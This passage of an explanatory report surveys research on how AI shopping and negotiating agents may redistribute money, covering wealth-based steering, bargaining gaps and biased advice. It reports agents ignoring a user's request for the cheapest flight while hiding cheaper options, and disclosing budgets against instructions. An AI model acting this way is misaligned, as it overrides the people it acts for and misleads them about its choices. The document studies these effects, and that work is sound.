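# Redistributive side effects of AI agents in everyday transactions

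## What would it mean for AI agents to redistribute money?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that searches, recommends, negotiates or buys for someone with little supervision. By late 2026, such agents could look for a television, compare the sellers and pay at the checkout. A redistributive side effect is an unintended shift of money between richer and poorer people, or between consumers and firms. It may occur if agents systematically favour some parties over others by a percent or two, even if no single deal looks odd. No study has yet measured how AI agents affect the distribution of income or wealth in an economy. The existing evidence comes from differences measured in experiments and from the record of earlier algorithms, and the rest is calculation or conjecture.

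If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a second-hand desk and the seller would accept $60, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The price determines how they split the $40 difference, which economists call the surplus. At $80, each gains $20. If an AI agent bargaining for the buyer settles at $82 instead, the buyer gains $18 and the seller $22. The desk still goes to the person who values it more, so no value is lost, but $2 has moved from the buyer to the seller.

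The buyer is the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for. The seller is the counterparty, which can also be a firm or another agent. A single desk sold at $82 proves very little, since bargaining is noisy and the next may sell for $78. The extra $2 is a tilt only if it is systematic, meaning that the difference in price, terms or allocation correlates with who a party is or which agent represents it. This tilt is 2.5% of the $80 price, which few buyers would notice, but it is a tenth of what the buyer stood to gain.

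An efficiency loss reduces the combined gain of buyer and seller, whereas a transfer only moves money between them. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $81 for an item that costs the seller $60. At a price of $80, the sale creates $21 of surplus. At $82 there is no sale, and nobody gets the $21. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) calculates these gains for an artificial subscription market in which two sellers add markups and a language model chooses between their offers. The buyer gains the value of the service minus the payment, *v* − *P*, and the seller gains the payment minus the cost of supply, *P* − *c*. The payment cancels out in the sum, leaving *v* − *c*. An extra markup of 4 a month on a twelve-month contract therefore moves 48 from the buyer to the seller without changing the total, provided the buyer picks the same offer as before. The total changes when the buyer's choice changes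 or when the transaction itself uses resources such as computing time.

This sum counts every dollar equally, no matter who holds it. Ning doesn't estimate how much more a dollar matters to a poor household than to a rich one, but an analysis of distribution has to include that difference. Two dollars is 0.01% of a $20,000 income and 0.001% of a $200,000 one. A tilt is regressive if it costs poorer people a larger share of their income, and progressive if it costs richer people a larger share. An agent that costs every buyer the same $2 therefore has a regressive effect, even though it treats rich and poor buyers alike.

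### Where a tilt can enter

The price a seller quotes is the most direct way to redistribute money. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, a commentary by Manchon (2026) with François Candelon and Paul-Louis Andres, describes a test in which 437 volunteers shopped for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, they saw four different prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. According to Instacart, which stopped the tests soon afterwards, the prices were assigned at random without using personal data. If that is right, some shoppers paid 20% more by chance, and the test didn't favour one kind of shopper over another, although it may well have favoured the seller. Personalised pricing, which critics and recent laws call surveillance pricing, goes further by using data about people to charge them different prices for the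 same item.

Agents could increase or reduce personalised pricing. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people who trust an agent will tell it a great deal about what they want, and that firms can set individual prices if they get this information. But an agent may instead withhold it to get its user a better price.

Bargaining is the second way AI agents could redistribute money. *The Coasean Singularity?* also suggests a simple reason why agents may change bargaining. People tire of haggling, but an agent needs only computing power to continue, so it can start negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead and keep going. If only one side has such an agent, that side is likely to get a better price. An agent's instructions also matter. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers influence AI shoppers, cites simulations in which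 seller agents obtained higher prices when told to anchor, meaning to name an early figure that pulls later offers towards it.

Finally, an agent can redistribute money without any price changing, by changing which option its principal buys. Someone searching Amazon in person sees sponsored and ordinary listings mixed together and can scroll past the first few, but, as Manchon notes, someone who sends an agent gets a short list and never sees the products it dropped. In the experiments of *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models almost exclusively recommended known brands when the products were otherwise identical. This advantage disappeared when the products differed in quality, so it would mainly affect markets for near-identical goods. Ranking options by the user's inferred wealth, with prices fixed, is called wealth-based steering. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues,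 2026) measured it in simulated choices of flights, health insurance and graduate programmes.

### Who gets the $2

In the desk sale, the person who gains is another consumer, the private seller. Whether that narrows or widens any gap between richer and poorer people depends on who sells desks and who buys them. It does neither if the buyer and seller have similar means.

If the seller is a shop, the $2 goes to its shareholders as profit, except for any part the shop passes on in wages or in lower prices elsewhere. A bias towards firms is therefore also a bias towards their shareholders, regardless of the buyer's wealth.

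The agent's operator can also take the money. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta is counting on transaction fees from online checkouts to cover the cost of running its free agent, Muse. A fee needn't bias the agent, but an operator that earns more from some sales than from others has a reason to care which product its agent picks. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a retail platform that earns commission on the two products it hosts and nothing on a third, which its AI can also find for the customer. The AI in the model ranks products honestly, by what suits the customer, so the platform loses commission when the wider search diverts sales to the third product. A real platform could be tempted to rank products differently. Shahidi and his co-authors therefore distinguish agents that users bring with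 them from agents that a platform supplies, and see a greater danger of steering in the platform's. However, a platform may throttle the access of a user's own agent or withhold data from it.

### The person or the agent

Suppose one buyer regularly pays $82 for an item and another pays $80 for the same item. Their agents may be equally good but respond to something about the person, such as an address, a job or a way of writing. Or the agents may treat everyone alike but differ in skill. Swapping the agents would help distinguish the two explanations. If the first buyer still pays $82, the extra $2 is tied to identity. If the second buyer now pays the higher price, it comes from an agent-quality gap, which is a difference in results between people represented by stronger and weaker agents.

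*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides the advantages of having agents into availability (whether someone can use one at all), quality and quantity. Quality includes intelligence, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and data, and disposition. Disposition matters because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in a job that calls for politeness. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when agents negotiate, the side with the less capable agent predictably loses. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial marketplace, agents of unequal strength represented real people.

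The two kinds of tilt can affect the same person. If the better agents require a subscription, people who can't afford one get worse deals even though no agent has taken their income into account. A cheaper or better basic agent would help them, whereas equal treatment by each agent would not, so the same technology could also narrow gaps. Rich people have long had brokers, lawyers and assistants to deal for them. Sharp and colleagues argue that widely available agents could do work that used to require costly expertise, from comparing prices to claiming public benefits.

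### When "favouring the wealthy" is ambiguous

An agent's effect isn't necessarily progressive just because richer users pay more. Suppose an agent shows a richer user a $900 television and a poorer user a $500 one. If the richer user values the $900 set at $1,100 and the $500 set at $600, the more expensive set gives that user a gain of $200 instead of $100, and the agent has done its job. If the richer user would have been just as happy with the cheaper set, the agent has wasted $400 of that user's money. The agent may have spared the poorer user an expense they couldn't afford, or it may have hidden a better product based on a guess about their means.

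We can't tell from prices alone which of these has happened. Priyanshu and colleagues measure the difference between the average prices recommended to richer and poorer users, and state that it has no clear welfare meaning because people with more money may prefer the better, more expensive option. They try to reduce the ambiguity in two ways. First, they check whether the richer user is recommended a higher class of product or just a more expensive product within the same class, where it's harder to justify the extra cost as better quality. Second, they have the user ask for the cheapest option. If the agent then recommends a more expensive product to the richer user, it is going against an instruction, even if that user might have preferred the product.

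### How much agents buy now

A tilt can affect only the part of a household's spending that passes through AI agents, called its mediated spending. The size of that part depends heavily on what one counts. Guo and colleagues distinguish assistance from delegation by who selects the product. Under assistance, the AI narrows the options and the person chooses, as with Amazon's Rufus or the shopping research in ChatGPT. Under delegation, the agent selects the product and the person at most approves the purchase. Meta's Muse, introduced in September 2026, can work this way. Full delegation requires no separate approval. OpenAI's Wallet, which came out in November, lets agents pay by card within limits that the customer sets.

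*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. It also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business. AI assistants still accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

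Delegation is tiny by comparison. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting that Landymore summarises. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, so the agent orders equal about five cents for every $100 of that earlier total. They are growing fast from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its merchant network in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so the early spending leans towards bigger items.

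The gap between advice and purchase seems likely to last a while. When Visa sent 22 personal agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also surveyed 289 US adults with some experience of AI and found that many were happy for an agent to do most of the work but wanted to keep oversight or the final say.

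Few shoppers yet use AI agents that bargain for them, but an agent can also redistribute money through biased rankings, which requires only that shoppers take its advice.

### From one deal to a noticeable shift

Four conditions must all hold before these effects move a noticeable amount of money. First, agents must tilt real deals, not only laboratory ones. Second, the tilt must have a consistent direction. Over a hundred sales like that of the desk, an agent that always costs the buyer $2 costs them $200 in total, while an agent that errs by $2 at random, equally often in either direction, will typically leave the buyer within $20 or so of where a neutral agent would have.

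The tilt must also be shared by many deals. If many agents each tilted deals differently, the effects would largely cancel out across an economy, but a single popular agent tilts every sale it handles in the same way. Muse alone placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter counted in the last week of November.

For AI agents to redistribute money, markets must also fail to undo the transfers they cause. Buyers might drop an agent that costs them money, and rival sellers might undercut the price it accepts. But sellers also adapt to the agents they face, and not always to the buyer's benefit. In Ning's simulated market, an AI buyer with a calculator found the best offer 84% of the time, against 69% for one that received verified total prices instead. When sellers tailored their markups and fee descriptions to each buyer, the worst outcome for consumers was better with the less accurate buyer,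 although that ranking did not hold reliably when Ning redrew the sample of scenarios.

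## Do agents treat people differently according to their apparent wealth?

Many agents do in simulations. In the largest experiment, most AI agents recommended more expensive flights and insurance to users who looked rich than to users who looked poor, even when their requests were identical. In a separate bargaining experiment, buyer agents with larger budgets won smaller discounts. Both effects can make richer buyers pay more, so they may well be progressive. But some language models have steered poorer students away from prestigious universities, and some have suggested lower salaries to women and refugees. There is very little evidence on whether a seller's agent concedes more to a wealthy customer.

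### The same request from rich and poor users

The main evidence comes from Priyanshu and colleagues, who ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models. In each trial, a user asked an agent for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. The agent searched a catalogue of 200 options with fixed prices and recommended five. Flights cost between $91 and $883, and insurance between $85 and $1,350 a month. The doctoral programmes ranged from a net cost of $61,000 a year to a net payment of $20,000 to the student.

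The 32 users were synthetic, and all had the name Alex. They differed in five attributes, each with two versions: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The researchers built every possible combination (2⁵ = 32), so each of the 16 rich users had a poor counterpart who matched on everything else. They then calculated the gap between the two groups:

Δ = E[*p* | rich] − E[*p* | poor]

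Here *p* is the average price of the five recommendations, and E[*p* | rich] is the average of *p* over the rich users. If an agent shows rich users flights that average $400 and poor users flights that average $300, Δ is $100.

Nobody told the agents to consider wealth. They had a tool for looking up the user's attributes and were free to ignore it. Twelve of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in at least 87% of trials. Eight models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain where they gave enough valid answers. These are the gaps for seven of the models when they had access to the full profile:

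| Model | Flights ($) | Insurance ($ a month) | Doctoral programmes ($ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 284 | 3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 217 | too few valid answers |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 141 | 133 | 3,827 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | 191 | 1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 122 | 763 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14 | 17 | −2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | 56 | 1,622 |

The insurance gap for Claude Opus 4.8 is about $3,400 a year. The flight gap grew with model size in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, from $13 for the smallest version to $74 for the middle one and $107 for the largest.

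Richer users got something for the extra money, so a gap of $198 isn't a loss of $198. Their recommendations leaned towards direct flights, better cabins, insurance with lower deductibles and higher-ranked universities. Because the rich and poor users were looking at different products, we can't compare these gaps with a tilt of 1% or 2% in the price of a single item.

The models largely steered the same users in the same direction. Even among rich users alone, the prices that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended had a correlation of 0.84, although different companies trained the two models. A user who switched from one company's agent to another's might therefore see little change.

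The researchers also ran agents that had no information about the user, to find out which group's recommendations had moved. Compared with those agents, personal data raised the average recommended flight price by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, it added $172 a month for rich users and subtracted only $14 for poor users, a change indistinguishable from zero. The imbalance was greatest when users expressed no view on price. Recommendations for rich users then moved up the catalogue's price ranking by 35.9 percentile points, while those for poor users moved down by 2.4, again indistinguishable from zero.

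So for flights and insurance, the agents steered rich users towards more expensive options more than they steered poor users towards cheaper ones. A rich user who stayed anonymous would have seen cheaper options. But for doctoral programmes, poor users moved down by 3.2 percentile points and rich users by only 1.0.

### What an inbox gives away

Agents can infer that someone is rich from their emails, without a profile. In another version of the experiment, the agent could open an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. Rich and poor users received emails with the same subject lines but different contents. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, the rich user had capital gains of $847,000 and the poor user had wages of $31,400. When agents could see only the subject lines, no model produced a significant gap. When they could open every email, the flight gap was on average a third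 as large as with direct access to the profile.

The gap was sometimes larger when agents could open fewer emails. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were $175 and $91. With a limit of two, Gemini opened both financial emails in 97% of trials, so it had little information about the user beyond their finances. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the other emails diluted the financial information.

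The researchers also tested a privacy setting that blocked one attribute at a time. Blocking the user's financial data brought the flight gap close to zero for all 13 models. Blocking any other attribute left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. Blocking employment data increased the insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month for GPT-5.5 and from $284 to $317 a month for Claude Opus 4.8, perhaps because the models gave more weight to the financial data they still had.

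However, blocking access to finances worked well in large part because of the experiment's design. The 32 users combined every level of wealth with every kind of job and neighbourhood, so an agent that couldn't see a user's finances couldn't infer them from anything else. Outside the experiment, executives in expensive neighbourhoods are usually richer than hourly workers in cheap ones. An agent could therefore infer much of what the setting hides from a user's job and neighbourhood, and would find more evidence in a real inbox.

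### When the user asks for the cheapest option

In some trials, the user told the agent to find the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor users, from the same catalogue. Each figure is an average over five recommendations, so even a perfect agent would average somewhat more than the catalogue's minimum of $91. But both groups made the same request, so a taste for better flights can't justify the $208 difference in average price.

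This is the clearest evidence of harm in the experiment because the user stated the goal and we can measure the failure in dollars. The failure was also hard to notice, because the agents rarely mentioned weighing cost against anything else and usually offered the more expensive flight without saying that a cheaper one existed.

Priyanshu and colleagues break this result down for three models, and two of them mostly avoided the failure. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Yet Opus had the largest gap overall, so an agent can steer heavily when the request is open and still mostly obey a clear instruction. The third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was older, and its successor took part in the same experiment.

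In other trials, the user set a limit, such as a flight under $200. This nearly closed the gap for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that an agent may take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option suited to the user's means, whereas a number leaves less to interpret. But part of the improvement is arithmetic, because if all five flights cost between $91 and $200, the averages for rich and poor users can't differ by more than $109. To set a limit, users also need to know roughly what a flight should cost, which is one of the things people use agents to find out.

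If the extra $208 is a pure loss, it is progressive, since it falls on the rich user. It is also trivial, at about 0.02% of that user's $847,000 in capital gains. It would matter more to someone earning $90,000 whose emails about a pension fund made them look richer than they were. The experiment did not test how agents treat such people, because its users were either wealthy or in financial trouble.

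Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that these two extremes may exaggerate the effect. The study involved no real users or purchases, and all the catalogues were American. They also dropped five of the 39 combinations of model and domain because the models invented too many options or prices. Each simulated user made a single request under neutral instructions, so longer conversations, long-term memory or an instruction not to profile the user could make the gap larger or smaller.

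### Larger budgets, smaller discounts

An agent that bargains may also respond to how much its user can spend. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew its own budget and had instructions to get the lowest possible price. For each product, the researchers tried five budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the wholesale cost.

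The average discount shrank as the budget grew. The difference between the highest and lowest average discounts was nearly 9 percentage points, or about $90 on a $1,000 product. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as it fell within the budget. They had the same instruction to bargain as the other agents, and the seller's costs were no higher.

Some of those 9 points are unavoidable, because a buyer with a small budget can only buy at a discount. If a laptop retails at $1,000 and the buyer's budget is $850, any deal within that budget is at least 15% off, however badly the agent bargains. A fairer test compares a budget equal to the retail price with one 20% above it, since neither requires a discount. There is some evidence of harm here too, as four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price when they had the largest budget. This often happened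 after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the agent revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary.

A budget isn't the same as wealth, since a rich user can set a low one. But Zhu and colleagues point out that a real agent might go by an account balance or a spending limit, in which case richer users would tend to overpay. Poorer users face a different risk, because small budgets made an agent more likely to agree to a price its user couldn't afford. The worst model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the budget about 12% of the time overall. An overdraft could easily cost a poor user more than overpaying costs a rich one. All nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the more recent ones exceeded budgets much less often.

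### Advice on universities, pay and savings

Showing someone cheaper options can also mean hiding better ones. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asked three small open models to recommend master's programmes to 360 synthetic students who differed in gender, nationality and economic class. It scored each university from 0 to 1 by its place in the QS world ranking. Mistral-7B's recommendations averaged 0.96 (about 44th place) for "high-class" students and 0.57 (about 513th) for "low-class" ones. The drop was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.90 to 0.79, and for Gemma-7B, from 0.65 to 0.55.

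The students had asked for places where they had a good chance of acceptance, and the basic request didn't mention their grades. The models may have treated money as a sign of academic strength, or they may have favoured affordable places. Either way, a poorer student who followed the advice might never apply to a top university that offers scholarships. The agents in the steering experiment followed a milder version of this pattern, recommending higher-ranked programmes to richer users and fully funded ones to poorer users. This saves poorer students money now but may reduce what they earn later, so it could be regressive over a lifetime even if it looks progressive at first.

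Models acting for a university favoured poorer applicants. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models as admissions officers for 60 American colleges. The models made nearly five million decisions on 30,000 synthetic applicants, whose grades and incomes were correlated as they are in real life. When the analysis controlled for academic performance, applicants poor enough to qualify for a fee waiver had 1.9 to 5.9 times the odds of admission of other applicants, depending on the model. At the most selective colleges, Google's Gemma 2 admitted 27% of applicants from the poorest fifth who had top academic records, more than four times its rate for applicants from the richest fifth with equally good records.

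But the models in this experiment responded mainly to explicit labels of hardship. Living in a richer postcode raised an applicant's odds by 3% to 8% for each step up a five-step scale. Private school pupils also did slightly better than public school pupils. So the same model could favour an applicant for being labelled as poor and, to a much smaller extent, mark them down for subtler signs of poverty.

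Advice on pay varies with other parts of a person's identity. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) asked four models from 2024 what salary a job applicant in Denver should request, varying the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status and repeating each question 30 times. Of the 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models often suggested lower salaries to women, people of colour and refugees, and higher ones to people who described themselves as expatriates.

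Models may treat people differently even when they don't state their identity. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, suggested lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men, which conflicts with the Denver results. The largest average difference was just over $400, less than 1% of a $50,000 salary. Nobody would notice that in a single answer, but someone who asks for the lower salary and gets it can lose money every year. Some users may have mentioned their identity in conversation, so writing style may not explain the whole difference.

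The largest percentage differences come from financial advice in India. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about synthetic clients who differed in gender, caste, education, district and other attributes. GPT-4o estimated each client's wealth, income and savings before and after following its advice. In these estimates, men ended up with an average of 46.8% more than otherwise identical women. Clients from the Scheduled Castes, a historically excluded group, ended up with about 114,000 rupees less than clients from the General category, which has no such history.

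These figures are the model's guesses about imaginary people, not returns on real savings. GPT-4o's estimates of starting wealth were already 60.1% higher for men. A few very large estimates also inflate the averages. By median, men started with 8% more and finished with 20% more. The gap in average final resources fell to 7.9% when the profiles named a district. Mahajan takes this as a sign that the model relies on gender when it lacks information about place. However, those profiles covered only young adults, and the gap was largest among older clients, so age may explain much of the fall.

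The content of the advice may matter more than the estimates. According to a second language model's comparison of the answers, GPT-4o more often steered women towards cautious saving and community support, and men towards investing and starting a business. If real clients followed such advice, men's savings would probably grow faster. The evidence for this difference in advice depends on the second model's judgement, because a simple keyword count showed little difference in the topics covered. Human reviewers agreed with that judgement in 97% of the 200 cases they checked.

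These studies of universities, pay and savings show that whether a model favors richer or poorer people depends on the decision. Their percentages may not apply to current agents, because none of the studies used a model released after 2025 and several used models far smaller than those that run today's shopping agents.

### Do agents concede more to high-status customers?

If a hotel guest mentions a private banker while complaining to the hotel's AI agent, the agent might offer a generous refund to keep a valuable customer, or a small one because the guest can afford the loss. Researchers have come close to testing this but have not done so. In *PrefBench* (2026), a seller's agent is given a description of the buyer and sets prices over several rounds, so the same set-up could compare rich and poor buyers. The agents in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) also set prices for each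 customer, but they are given past product choices and no personal details. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tests whether a real shopping assistant, Amazon's Rufus, serves speakers of different dialects equally well, but it measures quality of service, not price.

The closest thing to a direct test varies the other party's name. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 what opening offer a user should make to a named seller of a bicycle, a car or a house. These questions were part of an audit that ran 42 prompts with each of 40 names 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers. For the bicycle and the car, GPT-4 suggested much higher opening offers to sellers with names common among white Americans than to sellers with names common among Black Americans. It also suggested higher offers to men than to women. Five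 other models gave similar results.

In these cases, the buyer's adviser concedes more to a seller of higher social status. But a name indicates race and gender, and wealth only indirectly. The opening offer also may not be the final price, because the seller can refuse it.

The gap nearly disappeared when the prompt included an estimate of the item's value, such as $500 for the bicycle. That is encouraging, because most things in shops have a price and an agent can look up many of the rest. If current agents have this bias, it probably matters most for goods and services without an obvious market price, such as antiques or building work. Adding detail without a valuation was less reliable at reducing the gap. When Salinas and colleagues described the house but gave no price, a racial gap appeared that hadn't been there before.

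Later tests with names have found less difference in treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who submitted applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank the applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did. *EconEvals* (2025), which tests how language models make economic decisions, tried 36 user names on six models and found no significant racial difference in how patiently the models chose. The only gender difference was a small one in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 13.0% for impatience with women's names and 12.3% with men's.

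Developers may have trained models not to react to names, or the earlier results may have depended on how the researchers phrased their questions. Either way, we learn little about how agents respond to wealth. Every user in the steering experiment had the same name, and the gaps were still large, so an agent that passes a test with names can still treat people differently based on a tax return.

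### Why would an agent respond to wealth?

The simplest explanation is that models learn associations from their training text, where rich people presumably fly business class more often than poor people. This would explain why models from different companies steered the same users in the same direction. When GPT-4 advised on buying a house, its answers sometimes included the explicit assumption that a white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. If models rely on these associations when facts are missing, supplying the facts should reduce their influence, as the $500 valuation did for the bicycle.

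Agents may also treat personalisation as part of being helpful. Using someone's data is often right, since a person with diabetes needs different insurance from a healthy one. Developers train agents to use their tools, and nearly all the models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested looked up the user's finances without prompting. An agent that does this may then answer the question it thinks a rich person would have asked. The same tendency could help poorer people when the agent is judging them. When the models in the admissions experiment were asked to explain their decisions, they cited hardship as a reason to admit someone.

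However, a model that has the user's financial data doesn't necessarily steer. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials and had a flight gap of only $13, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 95% of trials and had a gap of $138. The experiment can't explain the difference because it recorded only what the models did, not how they arrived at it.

A buyer's agent may also reveal to the seller how much its user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), one copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a description of a customer and shopped for headphones for them, while another copy acted as the seller. The descriptions ranged from a graduate student to a serious audiophile. They didn't mention budgets, but the researchers had assigned each customer a maximum price between $50 and $500. A third copy read the conversation and estimated that maximum.

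The estimates rose by $1.00 for every $1 increase in the assigned maximum. When the agent had an exact budget and was told to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents. Deleting every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation still left an increase of 93 cents, because the way the agent shopped revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for. For example, an agent for the student might focus on a $40 difference between two models, while an agent for the audiophile asks about sound quality.

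The individual estimates were off by $48 on average, and the student's maximum came out at $88 instead of $50. Using the same model in every role may also have made the buyer's maximum easier to estimate. Still, a seller with this information could charge the audiophile more or offer the student a discount. Alavi and Nozari didn't test whether a seller's agent would do either, because they fixed the list prices and let the seller take off no more than 10%.

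## Do people with better agents get better deals?

People with better agents usually get better deals when both agents come from the same company. In a small market among Anthropic's staff, the stronger of two models sold the same items for about 13% more than the weaker one and bought them for about 12% less. When the agents come from different companies, the more capable model doesn't always get the better deal, and what people tell their agents may matter as much as the model. These gaps would move money from poorer to richer people only if richer people tended to have the better agents. That is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the gaps.

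### A market with two grades of agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings during one week in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and it posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking the employee for approval.

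The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, a lottery gave each person either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one run, in which every agent used Opus, led to an exchange of real goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants did not learn which run was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

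Because of the lottery, the people with Opus were not systematically keener traders or owners of nicer things. They completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, which is a lot when the average participant in the real run took part in about five. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05, and the median price was only $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

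The average participant in the real run made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. With that many deals, having Haiku instead of Opus would cost someone about $14 over the week, not counting the deals Haiku missed.

If the two models were equally good, chance would produce price differences this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers, so the result is fairly strong, but a repeat would be useful. Models were assigned by lottery, but as Anthropic acknowledges, the lottery didn't determine which deals went through. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the $2.68 comes from choosing whom to deal with rather than from haggling. The distinction matters for explaining the gap, but a seller who gets less money is worse off in either case.

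The gap may be a different size in other markets. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading with colleagues for small stakes, and at least one asked his agent to be nice. Second-hand goods also have no fixed price, which leaves much more room for bargaining than there is with a new television, which has a list price both sides can look up.

People with the weaker agent barely noticed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people could compare the outcomes of all four runs, but outside an experiment, the owner of the bike would see only the $38 and have little reason to switch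 agents.

### What a weak agent costs

Zhu and colleagues, who found that buyer agents won smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, also measured what a weak agent costs its user. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones. They compared results on the 39 negotiations that every pairing of agents completed, using the deals reached when both buyer and seller used DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline.

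| Weak agent | Extra payment when it buys | Lost revenue when it sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The weak sellers lost about 9.5% on average, several times as much as the weak buyers, partly because they had more to lose. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents settled on an average discount of 6.1% from the retail price, so a buyer whose agent won no discount would have paid only about 6.5% more. A strong buyer could push a weak seller's price down much further, towards the wholesale cost. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday shopping because houses dominate the totals, with the average payment at about $1.4 million.

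The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in a wider comparison. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer used GPT-3.5, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when the seller used GPT-3.5. If real markets work the same way, a weak agent is a bigger problem for people who sell for a living, such as small traders, than for people who mostly shop.

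Zhu and colleagues are more worried about shoppers, who may run small models on their own devices while big merchants run large ones in data centres. A consumer might then lose only 2% on a purchase, but would lose it on nearly every one. The money would go to firms, whether the consumer was rich or poor.

GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 are long out of date, but newer models show gaps as well. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A retailer's agent and a supplier's agent had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the retailer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Some of the negotiations paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer's share of the surplus was as follows:

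| | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses GPT-5.2** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **Buyer uses GPT-5-mini** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got a larger share of the surplus in either role. Upgrading the buyer's agent raised the buyer's share by 3 to 10 percentage points, and upgrading the seller's agent lowered it by 7 to 14 points, so the seller's model mattered more here as well. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly because it held out longer before agreeing. If a desk sells for about $80 and there is a $40 surplus to divide, 10 points are worth $4, or 5% of the price.

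### Why "better" is hard to define

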